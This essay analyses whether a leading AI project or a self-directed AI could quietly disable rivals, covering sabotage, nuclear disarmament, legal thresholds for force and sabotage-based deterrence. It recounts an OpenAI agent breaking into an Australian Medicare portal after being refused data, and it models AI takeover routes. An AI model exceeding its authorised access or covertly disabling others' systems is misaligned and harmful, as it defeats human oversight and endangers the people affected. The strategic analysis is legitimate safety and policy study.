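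This year's tests on browser flaws and simulated networks show that AI is now far better at hacking than it was when most of these arguments began. AI agents have also broken into real organisations this year without authorisation. Breaking into computer systems is therefore becoming easier, at least where the defences are ordinary.

Doing lasting damage to a chosen target is harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that there have been few very damaging cyberattacks, even in wars involving states with strong hacking forces. That record predates the latest models, so it may understate what a leader could do. They also report that AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five security levels, where the fifth can withstand a top-priority attack by a powerful state. A follower at the second or third level would be an easy target today. But it could use thousands of copies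 of its own AI to find and repair flaws, and whether those copies kept up would depend on how far they were behind the leader's AI.

### Technologies nobody has built

Bostrom and Yudkowsky have both imagined an AI whose molecular machines could build almost anything, including more of themselves, so it would need no army. This is the most complete explanation of how one project could defeat everyone quickly, but it has the least evidence behind it.

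Some evidence supports their view. Living cells are molecular machines that copy themselves, so physics permits machines of this general kind. AI has also learned to predict the shapes of many proteins, which once looked very hard. But predicting the shape of an existing protein is a long way from designing a general-purpose factory out of molecules. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that machines that place individual atoms could not work as their supporters described. Eric Drexler, who had popularised the idea, replied that Smalley was attacking a design he had never proposed. They published their exchange in 2003, and no experiment since has produced such a factory.

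An AI would probably have to run experiments to close that gap. If the design needed 50 experiments, one after another, and each took three days, they would take five months. A leader six months ahead would then have one month left to build and use the machines. If better thinking cut the number to ten, the experiments would take one month. How far intelligence can replace experiments matters here as it does in AI research, but experiments in chemistry can take longer than running code.

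Even if the technology worked, winning might still involve open force. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a period of covert preparation followed by an "overt implementation phase", in which the AI no longer hides and may begin with a strike against people. Such a strike would ordinarily count as an attack, even if it was prepared in secret.

Fearon complains that an argument becomes pointless if one side can invent any capability that physics allows, and he tries to set some limits. For example, no AI can predict a choice that a general makes by tossing a coin in private, or forecast a war in detail when it cannot get the necessary information. He admits that these limits are loose, but they are more useful than assuming that superintelligence can do anything or that it can do nothing new.

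### Stopping a laboratory, disarming a state

Disarming a nuclear state leaves much less room for failure than stopping a laboratory. The leader can make several attempts on a laboratory, and partial success still helps, since even a two-month delay puts the rival further behind. Against a nuclear state, the leader has to disable nearly all the weapons at about the same time, because a few surviving weapons could destroy several of its cities. Nuclear states spend a great deal to protect their ability to retaliate after a first attack, which is called second-strike capability.

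Suppose a state has 100 hidden weapons, and the leader has a 99% chance of disabling each one, independently of the others. The chance of disabling them all is only 37%. To have a 99% chance of disabling them all, the leader would need a 99.99% chance of disabling each one. The same arithmetic applies to missile defence. Aschenbrenner cites an Iranian attack on Israel with about 300 missiles and drones, of which the defenders reportedly stopped 99%. If those had been nuclear warheads, about three would have got through.

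Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They move underwater for months at a time, and a single American Ohio-class submarine can carry 20 missiles with several warheads each. Missile launchers on trucks can move, hide or mix with decoys. To find them all, the leader would have to combine reports from huge numbers of imperfect sensors and keep every position up to date until the moment it acted. Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that this problem may be impossible for any computer to solve once the defender uses enough deception.

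Command systems look more vulnerable, because one flaw might disable many weapons at once. The AI would then need to succeed once instead of a hundred times. But nuclear states already keep much of this equipment off outside networks, and they could isolate it more strictly. Cutting communications may not prevent retaliation. British submarine commanders, for instance, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack has destroyed the government.

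Fearon's most important point about a quiet victory is that disabling command systems would be temporary. To make the effect last, the leader would have to destroy the weapons physically or overthrow the government before engineers restored the systems, and either act would be visible to everyone.

Fearon also doubts that any leader would trust such a plan. It would involve thousands of steps, many dependent on equipment and people, and nobody could rehearse all of it against the real target. An AI might calculate a 99% chance of success, but its owners couldn't check the figure. An AI acting for itself might be less cautious, but Fearon says he has no considered view on that case.

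### Could the countermeasures keep up?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues against relying on today's deterrent. AI might pinpoint every mobile launcher, design a missile defence that leaves a rival unable to strike back, or produce a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide. It might also generate deceptions so elaborate that the rival no longer knows what is happening. Aschenbrenner goes further and imagines millions of tiny drones secretly finding and sabotaging nuclear forces, and factories making thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

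Fearon replies that rivals would develop countermeasures. They could add decoys, encrypt communications more heavily, build missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver weapons by some other means. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop, apparently in part because it worried about American defences. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, Fearon suggests, they could move to large lakes such as Superior or Baikal, out of reach of antisubmarine forces.

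The weak point in his reply is that rivals may respond too slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) observes that nuclear forces change very slowly. Construction of the first of America's new Columbia-class submarines formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead usually take a decade. If AI makes the leader's military research ten times as fast, a rival that needs ten years to respond would by then face the results of a century of research at the old pace.

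Some countermeasures are much faster than building a new submarine, though. Within weeks, a navy can send more of its existing boats to sea, and an army can move its launchers more often. The leader would also take longer to build and place its sensors than to do the research behind them. The world's oceans cover about 360 million square kilometres, so one sensor for every 100 square kilometres would take 3.6 million sensors. A factory making 10,000 a day would need almost a year, and ships would still have to put them in place. The leader would need far fewer if a rival's submarines stayed in known waters, but the rival would watch those waters most closely.

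On balance, Fearon's argument is stronger than his opponents' on whether a well-prepared nuclear state could be disarmed quietly within a few months. His opponents have a stronger case if the leader has several years and a large industrial lead, at least against a rival that fails to respond or has only a few weapons in predictable places, though by then the contest would look much more like an arms race than a silent victory.

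However, his argument mainly shows why a leader could not safely invade a nuclear state or coerce it over something vital. The leader might only want to stop that state's AI projects, which would not require disarming it. A nuclear threat is credible against an invasion, but it is much harder to believe that a government would use nuclear weapons because its companies were losing customers or its data centres kept having faults. A leader could therefore hold a nuclear state's AI back for some time, provided that the state did not feel its survival was in danger.

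### Common mistakes

The effects of a successful sabotage operation can be temporary, though people often treat them as permanent. Stuxnet damaged part of a plant, and the plant recovered. To stop a rival for good by sabotage, the leader would have to set it back at least as fast as it advanced. Suppose the leader can manage one operation every six months, and each sets the follower back two months. The follower still moves at two thirds of its normal speed, so it falls further behind but never stops. If it learns from each attack, so that each delay is half as long as the one before, the delays of two months, one month, two weeks and so on add up to no more than four months, however long the campaign lasts.

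It is also a mistake to assume that the other routes would defeat rivals for good. A company that buys out its rivals has to deal with new ones set up by their former staff, and a government that AI has won over may lose the next election. Only a method that prevents rivals from rebuilding would pass Govind Pimpale's test of halting everyone else.

Skill in software does not carry over at once to factories and armies. Fearon gives the example of an AI with a brilliant idea for drone swarms. Somebody still has to set up production and settle many small disputes about how to do it, and then an army has to learn to use the drones. Suppose a weapon normally takes ten years, three for design and seven for building, testing and training. If AI makes design 100 times as fast and changes nothing else, the weapon still takes just over seven years.

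Aschenbrenner answers that AI will also solve robotics, so that robots build the factories and then more robots. That could eventually remove the delay. But today's factories would have to build the first robots, using parts from suppliers all over the world. If this took two years, a project that started six months ahead would have to stay ahead the whole time, while its rivals watched the factories go up.

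## Judging whether quiet action would count as war

Turchin and Denkenberger argue, against the common view, that a quiet victory by the first AI would be military action. This matters because a government that believes it is under armed attack will claim a right to fight back, even if the other side thinks it has done nothing violent.

### Defining war by its effect

Turchin and Denkenberger start from Carl von Clausewitz's claim in *On War* (1832) that war is a continuation of politics by other means. They take this to mean that a side at war pursues its goals by using power against its opponent instead of negotiating. Clausewitz distinguished limited wars, which aim to change the enemy's will, from total wars, which aim to crush the enemy. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that the two kinds converge because a threat to an opponent's existence changes its will more strongly than anything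 else. Their extreme case is mutually assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being attacked.

They conclude that something is a war because of its effect on the opponent's will and existence, and that weapons, deaths and suffering are byproducts. A tank can help put out a fire on an oil rig, while fake news and cyberattacks can do great damage to an enemy without military hardware.

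Turchin and Denkenberger then apply this to AI. Suppose a superintelligent AI sends clouds of microscopic robots to disable a country's nuclear weapons. An outsider would see nothing violent, but the country would regard it as an act of war. They say the same of subtler methods, such as influencing people over the internet. However gentle the method, the victims "lose everything" because they can no longer shape the future according to their own goals.

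The claim that limited and total war converge is doubtful, since Britain and Argentina fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982 without either threatening the other's existence. But the argument about disarmament doesn't depend on it. A government that found its nuclear weapons no longer worked would have lost its main protection against invasion, and the absence of casualties would do little to reassure it.

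A more serious problem is that the definition covers too much. Turchin and Denkenberger describe military instruments as those able to kill an opponent or change his will "without negotiations". Suppose a company whose AI is a year ahead cuts its prices until a rival goes bankrupt. It has ended the rival's existence without negotiating, so by this definition it has waged war. The same would be true of a lawsuit that ruined the rival. The definition does exclude agreed deals, so it would count buying a rival as peaceful but underselling it as war, which few people would accept.

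The definition is wrong because it leaves out force. On the first page of *On War*, Clausewitz calls war "an act of force to compel our enemy to do our will". If war requires force, the price cut no longer counts as war. But then someone has to decide whether switching off a missile launcher with software counts as force.

### Does war require violence?

Thomas Rid, a scholar of security and technology, argued in 2012 that cyber war had never happened and probably never would. In Rid's view, an act of war has a political motive, is a means to an end, and is at least potentially lethal. He classifies an attack aimed mainly at things as sabotage. He also thinks somebody has eventually had to answer for every act of war in history, whereas saboteurs often stay hidden.

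Stone (2012) replies in *Cyber War Will Take Place!* that war needs force and violence but doesn't need deaths. Clausewitz had physical force in mind, meaning the capacity to cause physical change, and violence can damage objects as well as people. Stone's example is the American bombing of Schweinfurt in 1943. Two raids killed 203 and 276 people on the ground, but they were meant to destroy ball-bearing factories. Stone argues that these raids would not qualify as acts of war if an act of war had to be lethal.

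The example is weaker than Stone suggests, because Rid requires only that an act could kill someone, and bombing a town can. Stone is more convincing about secrecy. A state could use covert force to pursue a hidden political goal, and the damage would be the same whether or not anyone found out who did it.

Stone also explains how typing can be an act of force. A stiletto concentrates a gentle push onto a tiny point, so a little force does a lot of harm. Software can similarly turn a few keystrokes into a chain of events that wrecks a machine. On this view Stuxnet, which broke centrifuges, could be an act of war, though Rid considers it sabotage.

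Neither Stone's nor Rid's definition clearly covers an AI that disables nuclear weapons without breaking them. If the hardware is intact, there is no physical damage, which Stone requires. Rid's condition might be met, since the disarmed country would be exposed to a lethal attack, but only if the AI or its owners had weapons to attack with. Turchin and Denkenberger's definition fits this case best, although it is the worst one for bankruptcy.

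A reasonable compromise is to count quiet action as war if one side interferes with the other's people, property or systems without consent, and this seriously harms the other's ability to defend or govern itself. Disarming a nuclear state would count, but undercutting a competitor's prices would not. Some cases would still be hard to judge, such as propaganda that paralyses a government.

### Force and armed attack in the UN Charter

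Carayannis and Draper observe that states rarely declare war on each other now, and the UN Charter uses terms other than "war" in its rules on force. Article 2(4) prohibits the "threat or use of force" by one state against another. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Most states regard an armed attack as a particularly grave use of force, so a state can suffer illegal force without gaining the right to respond with armed force.

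In that case it can complain to the Security Council or take countermeasures, which are steps short of force that would otherwise be illegal, such as suspending a treaty obligation. The United States, unlike most other states, holds that any illegal use of force justifies armed self-defence. It might therefore consider a military response justified against an act that Germany would answer with countermeasures.

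The *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* is the best-known guide to how these rules apply to hacking. A NATO cyber defence centre in Estonia launched the project in 2009, and a group of legal experts published the first edition in 2013. The manual isn't binding. Under its central test, a cyber operation counts as force if its "scale and effects" are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that counts as force.

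In the Lieber Institute's *The Evolution of Cyber Jus ad Bellum Thresholds*, Michael Schmitt, who directed the project, traces the test to a 1986 International Court of Justice case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua. The court used "scale and effects" to identify armed attacks, and the Tallinn experts extended the test to uses of force in general. They also listed factors to consider, including how severe and immediate the effects are, how intrusive and how military the operation is, what it targets, and whether it suggests that military force will follow.

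The law therefore supports Turchin and Denkenberger on one point, since whether an operation counts as force depends on its effects and not on the type of weapon. But only some effects count. According to CCDCOE's *Use of force*, a page from the same NATO centre, the Charter's drafters rejected a proposal to extend the ban beyond armed force. If a foreign AI outcompetes all of a country's companies and they fail, the country may lose a great deal, but this would not be a use of force.

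The ban also applies only between states. An act by a company, a hacker or an AI breaks Article 2(4) only if the law attributes it to a state. Turchin and Denkenberger therefore oversimplify when they say that present laws recognise cyberterrorism as an act of war.

States widely agree that a state's cyber operation is a use of force if it injures people or physically damages property. They disagree more about operations that only stop things from working. Norway said in 2021 that sabotaging a country's banking system could be a use of force, while Italy called it controversial to include operations that cause only a loss of function. France went furthest, saying in 2019 that a cyberattack causing substantial economic damage could even be an armed attack. Governments have been slower to apply these positions. CCDCOE reports that, as of 2022, no victim of a non-destructive operation against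 critical infrastructure had called it a use of force.

Stuxnet is the best test of the thresholds because it destroyed equipment without any reported deaths. Schmitt told The Washington Times (2013) that the Tallinn experts all agreed Stuxnet was an act of force but disagreed on whether it was severe enough to be an armed attack. Arms Control Law's *Stuxnet an “Act of Force” Against Iran* (2013) reads this as allowing Iran to take countermeasures but not to defend itself with arms.

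*The Degrees of Force Exercised in the Cyber Battlespace* reaches a similar result by comparing three cases. It classifies the hacking during the 2008 war in South Ossetia as both a use of force and an act of armed conflict, the operation behind Stuxnet as a use of force only, and the spying of Unit 61398, a Chinese military hacking unit, as neither. Governments have so far been less ready than experts to call cyberattacks a use of force. Brazil noted in 2021 that no state was known to have claimed that a cyberattack broke the ban on force.

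### Four cases

The table applies these rules to four things a leader might do. The second column assumes that a company acts without any state directing it.

| Action | By a company | By a state | Armed self-defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a rival company | Lawful if regulators approve | Usually lawful | No |
| Erasing its research data | Crime | Unlawful intervention if it coerces another state | Very unlikely |
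| Disabling a state's data centres | Crime | Use of force if it damages equipment; otherwise probably unlawful intervention | Only if the harm is very severe |
| Disabling its nuclear command | Crime | Probably a use of force | Quite possibly |

According to the same 1986 judgment, intervention is unlawful when one state uses coercion to influence matters that another may decide for itself. Whether to have an AI programme is such a matter. Buying a company whose owners want to sell involves no coercion, though a government can still block the sale. Blackmailing the owners into selling would be a crime, but it wouldn't be force.

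Erasing a rival's data without permission is a crime in most countries. When a state does it to a foreign company, coercion of the company's government is harder to show, because the company isn't part of the government and a secret saboteur makes no demands. The case for coercion is stronger if the company's laboratory is part of a national programme.

The 2014 cyberattack on Sony Pictures shows how a government may treat this kind of case. The United States blamed North Korea for the attack, which wiped data from many of the company's computers. President Obama called it "cybervandalism", not an act of war, and the United States responded with sanctions. His wording was restrained, given that the American view of self-defence is unusually broad.

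Whether an attack on data centres counts as force depends heavily on the method. If an AI shut down all of a state's data centres for a week and they then restarted normally, only some states would call that loss of function force. If the AI instead made the cooling fail and the chips burn out, most states would call it force because the damage is physical. Consequences elsewhere also count, so the week-long shutdown would probably be a use of force too if a hospital depended on one of the data centres and patients died as a result.

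Even a use of force might not justify an armed reply. CCDCOE's *Cyber operation against the power grid* finds that a lack of destructive effects weighs strongly against calling an operation an armed attack. Some Tallinn experts disagreed for operations that severely affect critical infrastructure. A state that relied on its data centres for banking, health care and defence would have a better claim to have suffered an armed attack than one that used them only to train AI models.

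The law on nuclear command is less clear, but France has said that penetrating military systems to compromise French defences could be a use of force. France also says that a use of force is not an armed attack if its effects are limited or reversible. A leader that switched off a rival's nuclear command for an hour might therefore argue that this was not an armed attack.

The rival would have a strong case for calling the disabling of its command system an attack, because an enemy would do exactly that just before a nuclear strike. Australia and Israel both accept self-defence against an imminent attack as well as an actual one. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 listed attacks on nuclear command among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead the United States to use nuclear weapons. Russia's deterrence policy of 2020 also listed attacks on sites whose failure would undermine its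 nuclear response as possible grounds for nuclear use. Given these policies, it is hard to argue that nobody would call this military action. Any self-defence must still be necessary and proportionate, so a brief fault wouldn't automatically justify a large strike.

If an AI acting for itself disabled a country's nuclear command, with no state involved, it might not have broken Article 2(4). Schmitt lists as unsettled whether a state may use force in self-defence against attackers who don't act for a state, and whether it may do so on the territory where they are based. The AI's computers would still be in some country, and the victim might hold that country responsible.

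The law also hasn't settled whether a victim may add up several small attacks to reach the threshold for an armed attack. Suppose a leader damages a few hundred of a rival state's chips every month. No single operation looks like an armed attack, but after two years the rival may have lost a large part of its computing power. If the law counts each operation separately, the leader could do serious harm while staying below the threshold.

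### What the victim can see

These rules apply only once the victim knows that someone has acted against it. Frequent faults at a data centre may be due to bad equipment, bad luck or sabotage. If the victim believes they are accidental, it will not accuse anyone or retaliate, however the law would classify the act.

Sabotage gets harder to hide the more often it is repeated. If each of 20 operations independently has a 5% chance of being traced to the leader, the victim has a 64% chance of tracing at least one. It will then probably re-examine its earlier faults, and may blame the leader for some real accidents too. A leader that has to keep sabotaging a rival for years therefore can't count on secrecy the way a leader making a single attack might.

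The victim must also work out who was responsible. A technical investigation might identify the AI model without showing whether its owner ordered the operation, a thief was using a stolen copy, or the AI acted by itself, and these possibilities call for very different responses. Secrecy also limits what the leader can achieve, because a rival can't obey a demand if it doesn't know who is making it. This is less of a problem for sabotage meant only to delay the rival, which requires no demands.

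Whether the victim is a company or a state also matters. A company can call the police, sue or ask its government for help, but it has no right to armed self-defence. Its government may regard the incident as a crime against a private business or, if the company is important enough, as an attack on the country. Attacking a laboratory that its government sees as a strategic asset is therefore riskier than the laboratory's legal status suggests.

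### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password, and it read parts of internal files and created a small test file.

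Services Australia, the agency responsible, learned of this 83 days later, when OpenAI emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public in September. He called it "obviously unacceptable" and said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the agent's access "unauthorised" and the impact "relatively minor". Albanese said nobody was believed to have accessed personal information "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). The government set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, its electronic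 intelligence agency. The incident strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

In these remarks, Albanese and Marles treated the intrusion as a failure of security and of a company's control over its product. Neither called it an act of force or blamed the United States. That fits the law, since the agent damaged nothing and OpenAI is a private company.

This is some evidence that a government can suffer an intrusion by an AI without calling it military. The evidence is limited because the data were not sensitive, and OpenAI is from an allied country, had not intended the break-in and reported it itself. Australia might have used very different language if a Chinese government AI had deliberately disabled the portal, or if the target had been a defence network.

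The delay may be more useful evidence. A portal that Information Age calls a dated legacy system is probably a much easier place to hide than a nuclear command centre, but 83 days is nearly half of a six-month lead. Services Australia found out only because OpenAI emailed it, which a leader that meant to do harm would not have done.

### Judging an act from the wrong side

People often mistakenly judge an action by how it looks to the side that carries it out. OpenAI emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability", as a helpful outsider might report a flaw. Marles, speaking for the side that owned the website, said the agent had chosen to "scale the fence". Both descriptions are accurate, but someone who read only the email might have been surprised by how strongly the government reacted.

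With nuclear weapons the same mistake could be disastrous. Suppose a leader's AI disables a rival's launch systems for a day to prevent an accidental war. The leader knows that nobody will get hurt and that the systems will work again, but the rival's commanders know only that they have lost contact with their missiles. They have to decide whether to order the submarines to fire while they still can.

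## Predicting how rivals would respond to a growing lead

A government that expects a rival's AI to leave it helpless in a year has a reason to attack now, while its missiles still work. A growing lead can therefore start an open war before the leader is strong enough to win without one.

### The commitment problem

Because war destroys things that both sides want, two governments that agree on who would win should prefer a settlement that gives each side about what it would get by fighting. One reason they sometimes fight anyway, according to James Fearon's "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise to treat its rival fairly, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is strong enough to break it. The rival may therefore prefer a preventive attack, which aims to stop the other side from becoming stronger later, not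 to meet an imminent assault.

Robert Powell, another political scientist, argued in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) that the danger of war comes from large, rapid shifts in power. A rising state can make small yearly concessions to a rival that is losing ground slowly, but it may have no concession large enough to offer today if the rival is about to lose nearly everything at once.

Suppose a leader and a follower are competing over stakes worth 100 points. If the follower fights today, it expects to win 50 points but lose 15 to the damage of war, which leaves it with 35. If it waits until the leader has pulled ahead, it expects only 10, so it does better by fighting. If the leader also loses 15 points to the war, it ends up with 35 instead of the 90 it could have had in peace. The leader would therefore be better off giving the follower 25 points now to avoid the war, since it would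 still keep 65. Together with the 10 points it already expected from peace, the follower would have 35, so it would gain nothing by attacking.

The difficulty is finding something to offer the follower that the leader can't take back later. Money might be worth little if the leader comes to control the economy. The leader can't take back the weights of its best model, but sharing them would remove much of its lead. Secure nuclear weapons already help, because a follower that has them can expect to keep more if it waits.

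The follower's choice depends on its beliefs. The table assumes that the follower keeps 50 points if the lead turns out to be an illusion or if the follower catches up.

| Situation | Fight now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lead is certain | 35 | 10 | Fight |
| The lead has only a 30% chance of being real | 35 | 38 | Wait |
| The follower has an 80% chance of catching up | 35 | 42 | Wait |
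| War costs 45 points | 5 | 10 | Wait |
| The lead has a 60% chance of being real and war costs 30 | 20 | 26 | Wait |

With the original figure for the harm from war, the follower should fight only if it thinks the lead is more than 37.5% likely to be real. If it is sure the lead is real, it should wait only if its chance of catching up is above 62.5%, or if war would do it more than 40 points of harm. A nuclear war would do far more harm than that, so a deliberate, all-out attack on a nuclear-armed leader looks irrational on almost any figures.

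Sabotage is more tempting. Suppose it sets the follower back 5 points and has a 50% chance of removing the lead. The follower's expected score is then 25, compared with 10 for waiting. If sabotage also has a 10% chance of causing a nuclear war, which the follower counts as a loss of 100 points, the expected score falls to 12. That is still slightly better than waiting, so a desperate government might accept a serious risk of nuclear war even if it would never start one deliberately.

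### Would states really attack?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that shape the risk of preventive war and applies them to artificial general intelligence. The newsletter Import AI summarizes the paper as finding that AI will make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. It adds that an adviser who explains to political leaders how powerful AI might become may make them more willing to attack.

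How rivals respond may also depend on how soon they expect the leader to finish. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites a model by Bas and Coe (2016) in which a state watches a rival develop new weapons. In the model, the estimated time until the rival finishes predicts preventive war better than the existence of the weapons programme does. If AI is similar, a credible report that a leader is six months from superintelligence would be much more dangerous than the race has been so far.

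Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that states would attack. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and the two leading AI countries both have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless from outside. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Rendall and colleagues think a state might accept such a risk again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

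They also describe how a war could start by mistake. AI capability is harder to measure than a stock of planes and missiles, so each side might overestimate its own strength and expect to win. One side might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. Even if no AI could disarm a nuclear power, fear of being disarmed could make governments quick to fire in a crisis.

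Past attacks on weapons programmes support the doubts. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the countries bombed had nuclear weapons. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials discussed it in 1969, but neither country attacked. If the pattern holds, a country leading in AI would be fairly safe from bombing only if it had nuclear weapons.

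### Sabotage as deterrence

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to try to stop a rival's bid for dominance, and in *Superintelligence Strategy* they propose to make this expectation a source of stability. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each power knows that the others will sabotage any project that threatens to leave them helpless, so nobody tries. The possible responses become more severe in steps:

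1. Spies find out what the rival project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly tamper with its training, so that the finished model performs badly.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the cooling or power supply of its data centres.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centres, though Hendrycks and his co-authors think this will probably be unnecessary.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

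The proposal works only if rivals can see each other's projects and damage them. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives some good evidence that they could do the damage. Leading projects need hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money away from the race.

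Critics have questioned nearly every other part of the argument. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, separates it into three claims: China expects to lose almost all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence; China will sabotage the American project if it expects this; and the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. Suppose each claim has a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it. Deterrence then works in 34% of cases. In 15%, China attacks and the United States carries on, leaving them in open conflict. In the other 51%, China never responds, and the leader remains free to try to win without open war.

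David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that sabotage would hurt a determined rival enough to deter it. Iskander Rehman and his co-authors at RAND observe that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed. Using the earlier numbers, suppose the leader has 50 points if it doesn't try for dominance, 90 if it succeeds and 50 again if sabotage stops it. If the attempt itself uses up no points, the leader should always try, however good the saboteurs are. If the attempt uses up 10 points whether or not it succeeds, the leader should hold back only when sabotage has more than a 75% chance of working.

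Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a rival that won't stop, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and it might choose safer methods. They add that if the rival refused all demands for openness, others would have clear evidence of its intentions. This last point is weaker, because a company has good reasons to protect its models from thieves and criminals, and a rival government could easily mistake such security for preparation to dominate the world.

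Critics also doubt that rivals would see the danger in time. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states can't observe each other's progress as reliably as the proposal needs. Suppose a follower thinks there is a 5% chance that the leader's AI has begun an intelligence explosion. Its spies raise the alarm in 80% of cases where this is true and in 10% where it is false. After one alarm the chance rises to 30%, still below the 37.5% at which fighting was worthwhile in the example. After a second, independent alarm it rises to 77%, so a government that attacked then would still be wrong almost one time in four.

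Abecassis adds that full automation of AI research might lead to superintelligence in days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the transition at months or years. They may be right, but a government also needs time to notice, agree on what is happening and prepare an operation. OpenAI's intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal went unnoticed by its victim for 83 days.

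Others complain that the proposal has no clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw it at a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation of AI without people. They also argue that a vague threat can work, since nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack even though the United States has never said exactly what would trigger a nuclear response. The comparison is not very reassuring, because an attacker would gain little from blacking out the grid, whereas a state might expect superintelligence to give it control of the world. A vague line would also be easy to cross gradually, since AI companies are already giving their models more of the research to do.

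*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, argues that the proposal is much less dependable than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is obvious and the reply is devastating, but a victim may not know who sabotaged a training run. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference but think it doesn't matter, because a saboteur would act before the rival succeeds and wouldn't need to take credit. Their argument works for delaying a project, but less well for the rest of their plan, in which each act of sabotage is meant to warn the rival about the next.

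Their broadest answer is that states would be tempted to sabotage superintelligence projects whether or not anyone proposed it, so agreed limits and inspections would be better. They seem right about the temptation, but it is less clear that governments would accept inspections once they had started sabotaging each other.

Two other RAND proposals are meant to reduce the temptation itself. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry hard to disrupt and prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled forces, whoever is ahead. In the example, a state that could "ride out" a rival's lead might expect to keep 40 points by waiting instead of 10,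 and would no longer gain by fighting.

### The American nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country that could make atomic bombs. Several prominent people wanted to use this advantage before it disappeared. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured an early attack.

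The United States never attacked. One reason is that it had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 a year after that. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It expected up to 2.7 million deaths and a 30 to 40% loss of industrial capacity, but not a Soviet surrender. Soviet troops might meanwhile have overrun western Europe. American leaders also thought they had more time than they did. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one that August.

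Moral objections also mattered. President Truman publicly rejected preventive war in September 1950, calling it "the weapon of dictators". The American nuclear monopoly had ended by then, but some officials were still recommending an attack on the Soviet Union. The Air Force had just suspended the head of its war college for doing so in a newspaper interview.

The American nuclear monopoly is good evidence that a real lead doesn't have to end in domination or war, even when people openly call for using it. It didn't stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948. But it is a single case, and it differs from an AI race in at least four ways.

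- The side that expected to lose its advantage was the leader. In the AI scenario the follower expects to get weaker, and it may have nuclear weapons of its own.
- Atomic bombs didn't help anyone design better atomic bombs. A lead in self-improving AI might grow.
- Everyone knew that using the bomb meant killing enormous numbers of people. A leader who believes that AI can disarm a rival without bloodshed may feel less restraint.
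- The atomic lead lasted four years. Politicians may have only a few months in which to think about an AI lead.

The first difference matters most for predicting an attack. Unlike Truman, who could do nothing and still expect to be secure for years, a follower that believes it is about to lose everything can't expect to be safe if it waits.

During those four years, the Soviet Union gave its bomb project the highest priority, used stolen designs and kept a large army in Europe. Anyone predicting Soviet behaviour from the American lead alone would have missed most of this.

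### Rushing, seizing, combining and bargaining

A follower may launch a self-improving system before the system is ready. Suppose staying behind is worth 10 points to the follower and drawing level with the leader is worth 50. If an early launch has a 30% chance of drawing level, a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing, and otherwise no effect, the follower can expect 20 points, twice what it gets by waiting. The disaster would hurt the leader too, so the leader becomes less safe if its lead makes the follower desperate.

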